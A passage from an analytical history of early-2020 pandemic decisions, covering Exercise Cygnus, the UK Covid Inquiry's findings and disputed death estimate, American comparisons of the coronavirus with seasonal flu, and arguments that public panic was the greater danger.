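The official report on Cygnus, finished in 2017, concluded that British plans and resources were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and made 22 detailed recommendations. One weakness was social care. Hospitals planned to free beds by discharging patients, but local officials doubted that care homes and home helpers could look after them. The government did not release the report until October 2020, five months after a newspaper published a leaked copy.

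By June 2020 officials had completed eight of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus. Part of the delay came from preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. According to the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat at one stage assigned 56 of its 94 staff to that work, and parts of the flu programme stopped.

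Ministers defended the no-deal preparations. Hancock told the Inquiry that hospitals came within hours of running out of some intensive care drugs in 2020, and that stocks built up for a no-deal Brexit had prevented a shortage. Michael Gove, who had led the preparations, said they had trained officials for a crisis. Both men had campaigned for Brexit or served in the government pursuing it, but the drug stocks were a real benefit.

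Most of the Cygnus recommendations were about coping with mass illness. Officials carried out some of them, including drafting emergency legislation, a version of which Parliament passed as the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Finishing the other fourteen would have helped care homes and mortuaries, but it would not have given the country more tests, the need identified in Exercise Alice.

### From the first meeting of scientists to 2 March

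The government's scientific advisers met quickly through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together outside experts and government scientists in a crisis. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, records that Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, called SAGE's first precautionary meeting for 22 January, a day before the Wuhan lockdown. On 28 January, SAGE members noted early signs that some people without symptoms were passing on the virus.

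What ministers heard about the plans reassured them. When Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, asked Hancock in late January how ready the country was, Hancock answered that there were "full plans up to and including pandemic levels", which was true of flu. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023* (2023) shows that Hancock still objected to the phrase "absence of a plan" almost four years later, but agreed that the existing plan was for dealing with the consequences of a pandemic and not for suppressing one.

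Britain confirmed its first two cases on 31 January, the day it left the European Union. On 3 February the prime minister, Boris Johnson, warned in a speech about trade in Greenwich, London, that new diseases such as coronavirus might set off a panic and a desire to separate markets that would "go beyond what is medically rational" and do "real and unnecessary economic damage". He said some country then had to be ready to stand up for free exchange, and compared it to Superman changing out of his Clark Kent disguise.

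Johnson's speech made a limited charge of overreaction. He said that fear of the virus might do unnecessary economic damage, but he did not say the virus was harmless. WHO had taken a similar position four days earlier, when it declared an international emergency but advised countries not to restrict travel or trade. Nobody yet knew what response was medically rational, which weakened Johnson's argument. His own government became more cautious within days. On 4 February the Foreign Office told British citizens in China to leave if they could, and on 10 February Hancock declared the virus a serious and imminent threat to public health so that officials could detain people for isolation.

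Cummings told MPs in May 2021 that Johnson had regarded the virus in February 2020 as a scare story and "the new swine flu". By then Cummings was a bitter enemy of Johnson, so his account is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what Johnson said at Greenwich. It is also the most direct testimony that the false alarm of 2009 influenced a head of government in 2020.

The Cabinet did not meet between 14 and 25 February, around the school holidays, and COBR, the committee of ministers and officials that handles emergencies, did not meet between 19 and 26 February. These dates come from the World Socialist Web Site (2025), which is hostile to every government involved but quotes the Inquiry's second report at length. Johnson was staying at Chevening, a country house that foreign secretaries use, and Hallett found little sign that anyone briefed him on the virus while he was there.

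Britain's policy in February was to contain the virus by tracing contacts, but Public Health England could do this for only about five new cases a week, according to the minutes of SAGE's meeting on 18 February. Modellers thought it might manage fifty. In the same weeks, South Korea was expanding its testing to thousands of people a day.

The scientists were not giving strong warnings either. On 21 February the committee that advises on new respiratory viruses kept the official risk to the public at "moderate", although John Edmunds, one of its members, objected afterwards that it should be "high". By 27 February SAGE was working with a reasonable worst case in which 80% of the population caught the virus and 1% of those infected died. In a country of 67 million, that would be about 530,000 deaths. On 28 February officials announced the first patient known to have caught the virus inside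 Britain.

Johnson first chaired a COBR meeting on the virus on 2 March. Hancock had chaired the earlier meetings, which is normal when one department leads, but The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association, lists the prime minister's late arrival and his optimism among the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's criticisms. On 3 March the government published an action plan with four stages, which were contain, delay, research and mitigate. The plan, which the Inquiry later published as the exhibit *Coronavirus* (2024), allowed for up to a fifth of employees being off work in a "stretching scenario". The same day, Johnson told reporters that he had been shaking hands with everybody at a hospital, and the government's behavioural scientists advised that the public should be told to stop shaking hands.

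By 13 March the advisers realised that Britain had several times more cases than they had thought. At about this time one man in the government's inner circle wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" on his notepad. The person next to him replaced the last two words with an expletive, according to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. On 16 March Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and told households with symptoms to stay at home. He ordered the lockdown a week later.

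### "Too little, too late"

Hallett published her second report, the *Module 2 Report*, on 20 November 2025. It covers how the four governments of the United Kingdom made their decisions. In her statement on it, she summed up the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month", the same words the Independent Panel had used about the world as a whole. She blamed a lack of urgency at the top and "misleading assurances" that the country was ready. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* traces the assurances to the Department of Health and Social Care, which Hancock ran. It also says that too little testing left ministers unable to see how far the virus had spread.

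Hallett held, in a passage the Morning Star quotes, that the danger should have been clear by the end of January. That is a demanding standard, because much of what later persuaded people, such as the Italian outbreak, had not happened yet. Her case is stronger on what ministers could have done while still unsure. In February they could have bought tests and protective equipment and asked how a lockdown would work. These steps would have cost little if the virus had faded, and they would not have interfered with trade, which was Johnson's worry at Greenwich.

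She also criticised the failure to assume that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025). As in the United States, officials did not change their plans, even though advisers had noted the possibility in January.

Hallett thought SAGE's advice was of high quality but that the government never told it clearly what it was trying to achieve. SAGE's members answered the questions they received, and when they did not call for drastic action, ministers assumed that none was needed. When he testified to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Johnson accepted that he should have "twigged" sooner but said that he, the civil service and the scientific advisers had all "underestimated the scale and the pace of the challenge". The February minutes largely support his account of the advisers,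 but they do not explain why he was not engaged with the subject for ten days after the government had declared the virus a serious and imminent threat.

Hallett does not favour lockdowns, which she called "draconian", but she rejected the view that the lockdown of 23 March was a mistake, because by then the advice was clear and the alternative was deaths on a scale no government could accept. In her account the governments had no choice, but only because they had failed to act earlier. She thought that if they had brought in the voluntary measures of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or "conceivably" unnecessary.

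### Where the 23,000 comes from

The report's best-known finding is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. The estimate came from the Imperial College London epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and from a 2021 paper by his colleague Edward Knock and others.

Knock's team built a computer model in which people of different ages, including care home residents, infect one another. They adjusted it to match the hospital admissions, deaths and antibody surveys in each region of England, which let them estimate the reproduction number on each date. They then simulated the spring of 2020 again with that number falling a week earlier. Simulated deaths dropped from 48,600 to 25,600, a reduction of 23,000. The team gave a range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the lower toll, so the earlier fall could have avoided about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

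A rough calculation shows that the result is plausible. If infections double once in the week before people start keeping apart, starting a week earlier means the decline begins from half as many infections, and about half as many people die. Many estimates for March 2020 put the doubling time at three to four days. At that rate infections would double about twice in a week, and starting a week earlier would have cut deaths by about three quarters.

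The sharpest criticism came from the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official statistics watchdog, which wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, its head, Ed Humpherson, objected to the executive summary's claim that modelling had "established" the figure. He also found that the summary had misdescribed the modelling. Ferguson confirmed to him that the model had brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March by a week, but readers of the summary would think that it had brought forward only the lockdown.

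The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied the same day in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive and noted that the main report used "estimated" and "could have". He said the paper itself had not made clear that it also moved the voluntary measures. But he did not think this affected the conclusion, because Hallett had relied on a consensus among witnesses that the lockdown should have come a week earlier.

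The correction matters more than Connah acknowledged. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections in Britain were probably already falling before 23 March. If he is right, much of the benefit in the model came from people changing their behaviour after 16 March, and less came from the legal order. The figure would then be good evidence for acting a week earlier, but weak support for making the measures compulsory. This fits Hallett's suggestion that earlier voluntary measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary, though it is harder to reconcile with the headline.

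Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics who have long criticised lockdowns, went further, accusing the Inquiry in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. They were right about the wording, as Connah conceded. But any claim about what would have happened on a different date needs a model, including the claim that an earlier lockdown would have made no difference. A better reason for caution is that Ferguson's group had advised the government in March 2020 and was in effect assessing its own advice. The count also stops on 1 July, and some of the people spared by an earlier lockdown might have caught the virus in the autumn, before there was a vaccine.

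Former members of the government disputed the report more broadly. The BBC reported on the day that Cummings had attacked it as unreliable. Gove apologised for mistakes but defended the government's record, according to Newswav's *Covid inquiry latest*. Neither had an alternative estimate of the harm caused by the delay.

The figure of 23,000 deaths also reveals little about February, because it measures the effect of one week in March, when infections were growing fast and the case for action was already strong. Nobody has produced a comparable figure for the earlier weeks, because it would depend on how Britain would have used them. Earlier action might have had a very large effect if Britain had had South Korea's testing, but with the testing it did have, a more attentive government might still have ended up in lockdown, only sooner.

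### What changed afterwards

Hallett made ten recommendations in her first report, and several relate directly to Cygnus. She recommended that governments hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish the findings within three months and publish an action plan within six. She also called for "red teams" of outsiders to challenge the official reasoning, and for an independent statutory body to advise on emergencies. Finally, she recommended that governments consider a range of scenarios instead of relying on a single worst case. Officials had already begun to do this in 2022 by adding more general pandemic scenarios to the risk assessment.

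The UK Government (2025) replied to the first report in January 2025 and promised a national exercise. It held Exercise Pegasus that autumn, nine years after Cygnus. In March 2026 it responded to the second report, admitting failures and pointing to steps taken since, including a Resilience Action Plan. Britain had also admitted failures in the report on Cygnus, and it is too early to know whether ministers will carry out these promises more fully than the 22 recommendations from Cygnus.

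The Inquiry's third report, on the health service, also came out in March 2026. It found that health care "came close to collapse" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2026). This happened even with a lockdown in force, which makes it hard to argue that hospitals would have coped without drastic changes in people's behaviour.

The fourth report, in April 2026, dealt with vaccines, the one field in which the British state had acted on a coronavirus warning. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the government began funding research on vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics, including MERS. Some of the money went to a group at Oxford University, which was testing a MERS vaccine in volunteers by 2018. In January 2020 the group adapted the same design to the new virus, and the British regulator authorised the resulting vaccine on 30 December.

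## The comparison with seasonal flu, January to March 2020

American officials told the public throughout February 2020 that the risk from the new coronavirus was low. Many doctors made the same point by comparing it with seasonal flu, and President Trump did the same at the end of the month. Flu had killed thousands of Americans that winter, and the coronavirus had killed almost none. Several of these speakers went on to conclude that flu was the greater danger, but the death counts could not establish that.

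### Who made the comparison

William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, was among the first to compare the coronavirus with seasonal flu, on 24 January, the day after the Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan. "Coronavirus will be a blip on the horizon in comparison," he said. "The risk is trivial." KFF Health News quoted him in *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You*, which also gave figures for both diseases. Flu had made at least 13 million Americans ill that winter and killed 6,600, and in a bad year it killed up to 61,000. The coronavirus had killed 26 people worldwide, and the CDC had found it in two people in the United States.

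Schaffner had a sensible purpose, since fewer than half of American adults had been vaccinated against flu the previous winter. He thought people neglected flu because they were used to it, and feared the new virus because it was mysterious and came from somewhere exotic. Paul Offit, who directed the vaccine centre at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, joked in the same story that doctors should give flu a scarier name, such as "XZ-47 virus".

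According to The Dispatch's *Did the Media 'Minimize the Risk' of Coronavirus Early On?*, the television doctors Jennifer Ashton of ABC and John Torres of NBC told viewers on 25 January that the coronavirus was not yet as great a threat to the country as flu. On 8 February David Agus, a professor of medicine, said on CBS that the virus was "not going to cause a major issue in the United States". At about the same time the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, said in a speech at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that Americans were "more likely to get, to be hospitalized or to die from the flu", according to Scripps News' *Surgeon General*.

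On 18 February, the medical journal JAMA released an episode of its *JAMA Clinical Reviews* podcast titled *The 2020 Influenza Epidemic*, with the subtitle "More Serious Than Coronavirus in the US". Its description contrasted an estimated 14,000 flu deaths with a coronavirus that "affects few people in the US". The guest, Timothy Uyeki, was the chief medical officer of the CDC's flu division and also led the agency's coronavirus response team. A week later, according to KFF Health News, JAMA published a large infographic making a similar comparison.

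On 2 March, when the United States had recorded two coronavirus deaths, Offit said on public television that he could not imagine the virus doing even "one-tenth of the damage" that flu does to Americans each year (PBS transcript, *Dr. Paul Offit*, 2020). Asked how he knew, he compared the two deaths with CDC's estimate of 18,000 to 46,000 flu deaths so far that season.

Trump repeatedly compared the coronavirus to flu. *Trump's Deceptive Comparison of the Coronavirus to the Flu* (FactCheck.org, 2020) collects his remarks. On 26 February he told reporters he had been shocked to learn that flu killed 25,000 to 69,000 Americans a year. Two days later he told a rally in South Carolina that the average was 35,000, that the coronavirus had killed nobody in the country, and that "the press is in hysteria mode". On 9 March he wrote on Twitter that flu had killed 37,000 Americans the year before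 and "nothing is shut down", whereas the coronavirus had caused 22 deaths. He repeated the argument on 24 March, when much of the country had closed, and added that car accidents killed many more people and nobody told the car companies to stop making cars.

In private, Trump had compared the two diseases by the chance of dying once infected. On 7 February he told the journalist Bob Woodward, who was recording the conversation, that the virus was "deadly stuff" and might be five times more lethal than flu, which is close to what scientists later found. His public remarks were almost all about total deaths to date, a measure by which any new disease looks small. On 19 March he told Woodward that he had played the danger down on purpose.

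### Sixteen doublings

The statements by Adams, Ashton and Torres were true. An American picked at random in early February was far more likely to die of flu that month than of the coronavirus. This was useful to anyone deciding whether to get a flu vaccine.

Schaffner, Agus and Offit were making predictions, and a running total is nearly useless for that. If a virus has killed one person and its death toll doubles every three days, the toll reaches 1,024 after ten doublings and 65,536 after sixteen, or 48 days. That is more than the 61,000 people flu kills in a bad year. The table shows the same calculation for the figures that Offit and Trump used.

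| Starting point | US coronavirus deaths | Flu deaths to overtake | Doublings needed | Date reached if deaths double every three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reported death, 29 February | 1 | 61,000 (a bad year) | 16 | 17 April |
| Offit, 2 March | 2 | 46,000 (top of CDC's range) | 15 | 16 April |
| Trump, 9 March | 22 | 37,000 (the year before) | 11 | 11 April |
| Trump, 10 March | 26 | 8,000 (the season so far) | 9 | 6 April |

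The real epidemic grew somewhat more slowly. The United States reached about 60,000 reported deaths at the end of April, two months after the first, so deaths doubled every four days or slightly less on average. Deaths stopped growing exponentially in April, after most Americans had begun to stay at home.

The three-day figure is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If deaths had doubled once a week, they would have passed 61,000 on 20 June. Public information was enough to do the calculation in January. The story that quoted Schaffner reported that each patient appeared to infect about two others and that nobody had antibodies against the virus. Since each round of infection lasted about five days, cases would double about every five days.

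Doubling always stops eventually, and sometimes it stops early, as it did with SARS, which killed 774 people and disappeared. The calculation is therefore not a forecast, and Schaffner could have accepted every step of it and still been right. But it does show that anyone who concluded that flu was the greater danger because it had killed more people needed a reason to expect the coronavirus to stop doubling early. Seasonal flu has well-known limits, since many people are partly immune, a vaccine exists and the season ends each spring. For the coronavirus, the reason had to be something else, such as successful isolation of the sick or warm weather.

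Offit gave no such reason in the interview. He said that the virus would spread much as flu does, that it would be very hard to contain once people with mild illness were passing it on, and that its death rate was somewhat higher than flu's. Those premises point to at least as much damage as flu, especially in a population without immunity, yet he forecast less than a tenth as much. KFF Health News later reported that he had expected the virus to fade in the summer, but that was a hope based on other respiratory viruses. Offit has since made fun of himself for the forecast, saying, "If you're going to be wrong, be wrong in front of millions of people."

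The risk would not have been trivial even if there had been good reason to expect the virus to fade. Someone in late January might have given the virus only a one-in-twenty chance of infecting half of the 330 million people in the United States, and expected it to kill 1% of those infected. That outcome would mean 1.65 million deaths. Multiplied by the one-in-twenty chance, that is an average of about 82,000 deaths, more than flu kills in a bad year. Schaffner's guess about the most likely outcome was reasonable, but his statement covered only that outcome.

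Trump's version had a further weakness. He argued that a country that stays open for flu should stay open for the coronavirus. Some of the harm from flu is avoidable, and Americans accept it, so it was fair to ask why they should treat another disease differently. But coronavirus cases, unlike car accidents, could multiply from week to week. By 24 March the comparison was also unfair because people were already staying away from one another, which had prevented many deaths.

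### What was public, and when

Whether the forecasts were reasonable depends on what a specialist could have known at the time. The main facts came out in this order, starting the day after WHO announced that the virus spreads between people.

- 22 January: American officials say that sustained spread between people is possible, according to KFF Health News' *What We Know About Wuhan Coronavirus* (2020), but the illness looks much milder than SARS.
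- 24 January: China has more than 800 known cases and 26 deaths, and British researchers estimate that the true number of infections is 4,000.
- 3 February: CDC (2020) notes in its daily key points that the virus has spread between people in the United States and that an infected person without symptoms has passed it on.
- 7 February: CDC rates the potential global threat as high and the immediate risk to most Americans as low. The world has more than 31,500 known cases and at least 638 deaths.
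- 14 February: China reports that 1,716 of its health workers have caught the virus.
- 20 February: The columnist Michael Gerson writes, in a piece excerpted by KFF Health News, that the reported numbers imply a death rate above 2%, compared with 0.1% for seasonal flu.
- 26 February: CDC confirms a possible case of community spread in the United States.
- 11 March: Osterholm tells Bergen (2020) that deaths will far surpass those of any severe flu season.

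The figures for 24 January already suggested something worse than flu. Dividing deaths by known cases gave a fatality rate of about 3%. Dividing them by the British estimate of infections gave 0.65%, still more than six times the rate for flu, and some of the patients would die later. But the British estimate might have been too low, and 26 deaths were very few to reason from. Gerson noted that health experts were hoping China had missed a huge number of mild infections.

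Evidence on how many patients would need hospital care came more slowly. CDC estimates implied that about 1% of Americans who caught flu that winter were hospitalized. Osterholm concluded from the Chinese data that 5% to 10% of COVID-19 cases would become severe. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the flu figure includes an estimate of unrecorded mild illness and the Chinese figure mostly leaves it out, but the gap was large enough to justify worry about hospital beds. Osterholm said that American intensive care units were "absolutely not" equipped for it.

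Spread by people without symptoms was the hardest fact to establish. Mark Wilson, an epidemiologist at the University of Michigan, defended the specialists who doubted the first reports of it, telling KFF Health News that accepting a finding without corroboration "can be just as bad as missing a new finding". That is a good rule in general but a worse one in this epidemic, where the two errors had very different consequences. CDC had also thought the finding solid enough to include in its key points on 3 February.

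The word "flu" added to the confusion. JAMA (2020) summarised an interview with Anthony Fauci on 7 February by saying that the virus appeared to be "acting more like bad pandemic influenza" than like SARS, with efficient spread and a lower death rate. This comparison was alarming to specialists, because a bad flu pandemic was the disaster that British and American planners had rehearsed, but most of the public thought of flu as an illness that kept them in bed for a week.

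A cautious forecast that flu would kill more Americans than the new virus was therefore defensible until about the first week of February. It assumed that the virus would be contained, as SARS had been. After 7 February the forecast was weak, because the virus was known to spread efficiently and probably from people without symptoms. The only thing in the forecast's favour was the lack of known cases in American cities, where CDC had tested hardly anyone. Nothing supported it after 26 February, and Offit's forecast and nearly all of Trump's comparisons came after that date. Schaffner's word "trivial" was too strong even when he said it.

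### Fauci's defence

Fauci has given the best defence of the specialists who misjudged the virus in January. He told KFF Health News about a year later that scientists could not have predicted from what they knew how dangerous it would become, and that it had been reasonable to expect another SARS. This is a stronger argument than the comparison with flu alone, because SARS was a reason to expect the epidemic to stop. SARS infected only eight Americans and killed none. If the new virus had behaved the same way, flu would have killed far more Americans.

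The defence is weaker after early February, though. By 7 February Fauci was describing a virus that behaved less like SARS than like a bad pandemic flu. Ten days later he told the editorial board of USA Today that the danger to Americans was "minuscule", and at about that time he told a Washington radio station that their risk from flu was greater, as Pointer (2020), in *US coronavirus cases still at 15*, reported. In both interviews he added more worrying remarks. He told the radio station that health officials were already acting as if there were a pandemic. He told USA Today that CDC would start testing patients with flu-like symptoms in five cities, and that if the virus turned up, "we've got a problem", according to Hot Air's *As Trump played down virus, health experts' alarm grew* (2020), but the newspaper's headline quoted only "minuscule".

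Fauci was more careful than most, and it is not his fault that a newspaper dropped the caveat. But the caveat was the most informative part of his statement, because nobody could be sure the risk was low without searching for hidden cases, and CDC, with its faulty kits, had barely begun to look. Saying that the risk is minuscule but that a test next week may show otherwise amounts to telling the public to prepare, though few people will understand it that way.

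He also asked what ordinary people would have done if officials had told them to close the country "because of three or four cases". They would have refused, and probably rightly. But officials could have ordered masks and tests while they waited for better evidence, instead of either closing the country or calling the risk minuscule. Fauci's own institute took this approach to vaccines. Its scientists met on 10 January and began work on one five days later, although they knew the outbreak might end before anyone needed it. Fauci recalled reasoning that "we couldn't take the chance", and telling them not to worry about the money.

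Other specialists drew the same conclusion as Fauci's institute from the same information. Daniel Lucey of Georgetown University called the pneumonia "Disease X" on 7 January, after the unknown pathogen on WHO's list. Amesh Adalja, who had led the 2018 study of pandemic pathogens at Johns Hopkins, began writing about the virus on 20 January and recognised the features his team had described. Saad Omer, the director of the Yale Institute for Global Health, made the case most clearly in the New York Times on 23 January. The Dispatch quotes him as writing that "we don't know how bad it will get", but that there was no excuse for not preparing for the worst, a claim that would have been just as sound if the virus had faded.

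### Estimated flu deaths and counted COVID-19 deaths

By late April the comparison no longer had its original basis, because COVID-19 had killed about as many Americans as a bad flu season. Some commentators took this as proof that the disease was no worse than flu. On 28 April Joseph Curl, a columnist for The Washington Times (2020), wrote that the virus had killed 56,749 Americans, compared with more than 80,000 in the 2017 to 2018 flu season, and called it "a bad flu at worst".

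Emergency doctors could see that something was wrong with the comparison, because no flu season had filled their hospitals in the same way. Faust and del Rio (2020), in *Assessment of Deaths From COVID-19 and From Seasonal Influenza*, explained why comparing the totals was misleading. Doctors do not have to report adult flu deaths, and they miss many of them, so CDC estimates the total with a statistical model. For the six seasons from 2013 to 2019, it estimated between 23,000 and 61,000 deaths a season. Counted flu deaths ranged from 3,448 to 15,620 a season, on average about a sixth of the estimates. By contrast, most of the COVID-19 deaths in the daily news were counted individually, in people with laboratory-confirmed infections.

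Faust and del Rio compared reported COVID-19 deaths with reported flu deaths. In the week ending 21 April, American authorities reported 15,455 COVID-19 deaths. In the worst week of each of the previous seven flu seasons, they had counted between 351 and 1,626 flu deaths. Reported COVID-19 deaths were therefore 9.5 to 44 times as high as flu deaths at their peak, and about 20 times as high on average. The 60,000 COVID-19 deaths up to the end of April were only 1.0 to 2.6 times CDC's estimates of deaths for whole flu seasons.

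The difference between estimated and counted flu deaths was public in March. The day after Trump's remarks of 24 March, The Intercept (2020) reported that laboratory tests had confirmed only 7,428 American flu deaths in 2019. German authorities also estimated far more flu deaths than were reported, with 25,100 estimated and 1,674 reported for the 2017–18 season, according to *Influenza-associated in-hospital mortality during the 2017/2018 influenza season*.

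But the 20-fold ratio is probably too high. In April 2020 doctors were looking for COVID-19 in almost every patient with breathing trouble, which they had never done for flu, so they must have identified a larger share of COVID-19 deaths than of flu deaths. Faust and del Rio wrote that either the CDC was overstating flu deaths or the country was undercounting COVID-19 deaths, or both.

A fairer method is to measure excess deaths for both diseases. *Excess Deaths during Influenza and Coronavirus Disease and Infection-Fatality Rate* estimates 9,554 excess deaths in the Netherlands during eight weeks of spring 2020, and 9,373 during the severe flu epidemic of 2017 to 2018. The similar totals seem to support Curl, but the COVID-19 deaths came in a much shorter time, at 41% above the expected level compared with 18% for the flu, and despite a partial shutdown of the country. If people had not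 been avoiding one another, COVID-19 would have killed far more people.

The infection fatality rate is therefore the better guide to how dangerous the virus was. It had become much clearer by the summer.

- The Dutch team combined excess deaths with early antibody surveys and estimated an infection fatality rate of 1%.
- On the cruise ship Diamond Princess, 13 of 712 infected people had died by late April, or 1.8%. Most passengers were elderly, and Faust and del Rio put the rate for a population of normal age at about 0.5%.
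- In China, researchers who corrected the case fatality rate for delays, age and missed cases arrived at 1.38%, which *Cardiovascular implications of COVID-19 versus influenza infection* describes as almost 15 times the rate for seasonal flu.
- Fauci had told Congress in March, as Relias Media's *Questions* reported, that the crude rate was about 3%, and about 1% once one counted mild and silent infections.

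The death rate usually given for flu is 0.1%, so on these estimates a person infected with COVID-19 was five to fifteen times as likely to die as a person with flu. The real gap is somewhat wider, because the flu figure leaves out people who catch flu and never feel ill. In hard-hit rich countries, COVID-19 also took two to nine times as many years of life as flu does in a typical year, according to *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries*.

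In his column, Curl divided New York City's 16,249 deaths by the 1.8 million residents who had probably caught the virus and got a fatality rate of 0.89%. That was about nine times the flu rate, but he presented it as good news because it was lower than the rates in the press. He gave more weight to surveys from Los Angeles and Helsinki that implied a rate below 0.2%.

The Washington Times later added a "Clarification" stating that COVID-19 "has proved to be far deadlier than the flu". It gives 352,004 American COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 51,646 deaths for the 2017–18 flu season, a figure CDC had lowered from the 80,000 that Curl used. By the lower figure, COVID-19 had already killed more Americans than that flu season when his column appeared. The note then calculates that COVID-19 was 14 times as deadly by dividing COVID-19 deaths by confirmed cases and flu deaths by estimated cases. The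 conclusion is about right, but the method repeats the mistake of comparing a count with an estimate.

### What playing down the virus did to viewers

Trump made his flu comparison of 4 March in an interview with Sean Hannity on Fox News. Hannity's evening programme and Tucker Carlson's, which aired just before it on the same channel, were the two most popular on American cable television. The two programmes covered the virus so differently that economists could use them to study the effects of reassurance (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022, *Opinions as Facts*).

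Carlson and Hannity were both conservatives who supported Trump, and a computer comparison of their 2019 transcripts showed that they covered similar subjects in similar ways. Carlson warned about the virus from late January through February, although he later hosted a virologist who claimed that China had built it as a weapon. Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February, and then played it down and accused the Democrats of exploiting it. By mid-March he was treating it as seriously as Carlson. To check this, the economists paid five readers per episode to judge whether the script indicated that the virus was likely to cause many deaths or serious illnesses in the United States.

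They then surveyed 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over on 3 April, asking when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more or avoiding large events. Hannity's viewers had done so four to five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's three to four days earlier. The survey alone proves little, because people were recalling dates from weeks before, and those who didn't want to worry may have preferred Hannity to begin with.

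So the economists first compared COVID-19 deaths in counties where Hannity was more popular relative to Carlson with deaths in counties where he was less so, controlling for factors such as age, income, health care, voting and the overall popularity of Fox. An increase of one standard deviation in Hannity's relative viewership was associated with 4% more deaths by 28 March and 9% more by 11 April.

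Unmeasured differences between the counties could still have produced that result, so the team looked for something that affected which programme people watched but had no other connection with the virus. In some places more people have the television on at Hannity's hour, whatever the channel. Where Fox is also popular, more of them will end up watching Hannity by habit. The economists multiplied non-Fox viewing at that hour by Fox's popularity outside the two programmes' hours, and used the product to predict how much more Hannity than Carlson each area would watch. They controlled for each quantity separately, so that a liking for Fox or for late television could not produce the result.

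By this method, a one standard deviation increase in Hannity viewing was associated with 26% more deaths by 28 March, 38% more by 4 April and 33% more by 11 April. The timing fits the explanation, since the gap between the programmes was widest in mid-February, the gap in viewers' behaviour peaked about two weeks later, and gaps in cases and then deaths followed. If the cause were a general difference between the audiences, the gaps would not have faded just after the two hosts began to agree.

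The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The second method gives an estimate six times as large as the first for 28 March, and the figure for 11 April is only weakly significant. The result weakened but did not disappear when the team left out California, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Washington, where the early outbreaks were concentrated. The mechanism is also partly a guess. Phone location data showed that Hannity's audience was at most 0.8 percentage points less likely to stay at home, and a second set of phone data showed no clear effect. The economists think that hand-washing and distancing mattered more, but only the survey supports this.

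The study also measures only the difference between two programmes, so it cannot show whether Hannity's reassurances increased deaths among his viewers or Carlson's warnings reduced deaths among his. It covers everything the hosts said about the virus and does not separately estimate the effect of comparisons with flu. Most of the doctors who made those comparisons were on other channels, and many changed their minds within weeks. By the end of February, Agus was telling CBS viewers to plan for quarantine as if "a big storm was coming".

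## The claim that panic was the greater danger

In February 2020 a person could accept that the coronavirus was dangerous and still think that fear of it would do more harm. Many who made this charge of overreaction wrote about how the mind handles frightening news and what frightened people do to markets and their neighbours, and said little about the virus itself.

### Probability neglect

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who had overseen federal regulation under Barack Obama, made the best case for this view in a Bloomberg Opinion column on 28 February. He wrote that nobody could yet say how large the threat was, but that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". He blamed "probability neglect". *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002), an essay from the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, argues that people gripped by strong emotion think about how bad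 an outcome would be and hardly at all about how likely it is.

His main evidence was an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median offer was $7 from people facing a 1% chance of the shock and $10 from people facing a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20 instead, the median offers were $1 and $18 at the same odds, so people could take account of the odds when the outcome did not frighten them.

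Sunstein thought the virus would have the same effect as the shock, because it was new and could kill. Most people in North America and Europe did "not need to worry much" about catching it, he wrote, even if travelling to Italy. Unless the disease was contained soon, fear would cause more economic and social damage than the risk warranted, as people cancelled holidays and share prices fell. He wanted officials to tell people the odds directly.

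The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who had criticised WHO over swine flu, once estimated that about 1,500 Americans died on the roads in the year after the 2001 attacks because fear led them to drive instead of fly. In an article on 12 March 2020, he compared the reaction to the coronavirus with the reaction to terrorism and called for more "risk literacy". *Don't trust the psychologists on coronavirus* (Ritchie, 2020) collected this article and several like it. In early February, when the United States had 12 confirmed cases, the psychologist David DeSteno wrote in The New York Times that fear was distorting people's judgement of the danger. Two days later the same newspaper quoted Paul Slovic, a pioneer of research on risk perception, who thought the public was dwelling on deaths and forgetting the "98% or so" who recovered. But a disease that kills 2% of its patients is about twenty times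 as deadly as seasonal flu, so Slovic's figure was a reason for alarm.

### The missing odds

Sunstein admitted in his first sentence that he did not know the odds, so he could not show that people were more frightened than the odds justified. He knew only that the risk was low for most Americans on the day he wrote, but someone cancelling an April holiday was thinking about the risk in April. He also expected fear to be excessive if containment failed, though the odds would then rise and fear would be better justified.

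The experiment could not supply the missing evidence. As Ritchie pointed out, it used 156 students and an imaginary shock. It showed only that people respond too little to differences in risk, not which price was wrong. Perhaps $7 was too much to pay to avoid a 1% chance of a shock, or perhaps $10 was too little to avoid a near-certain one. A public that neglects probability may also fail to react when a small risk becomes a large one.

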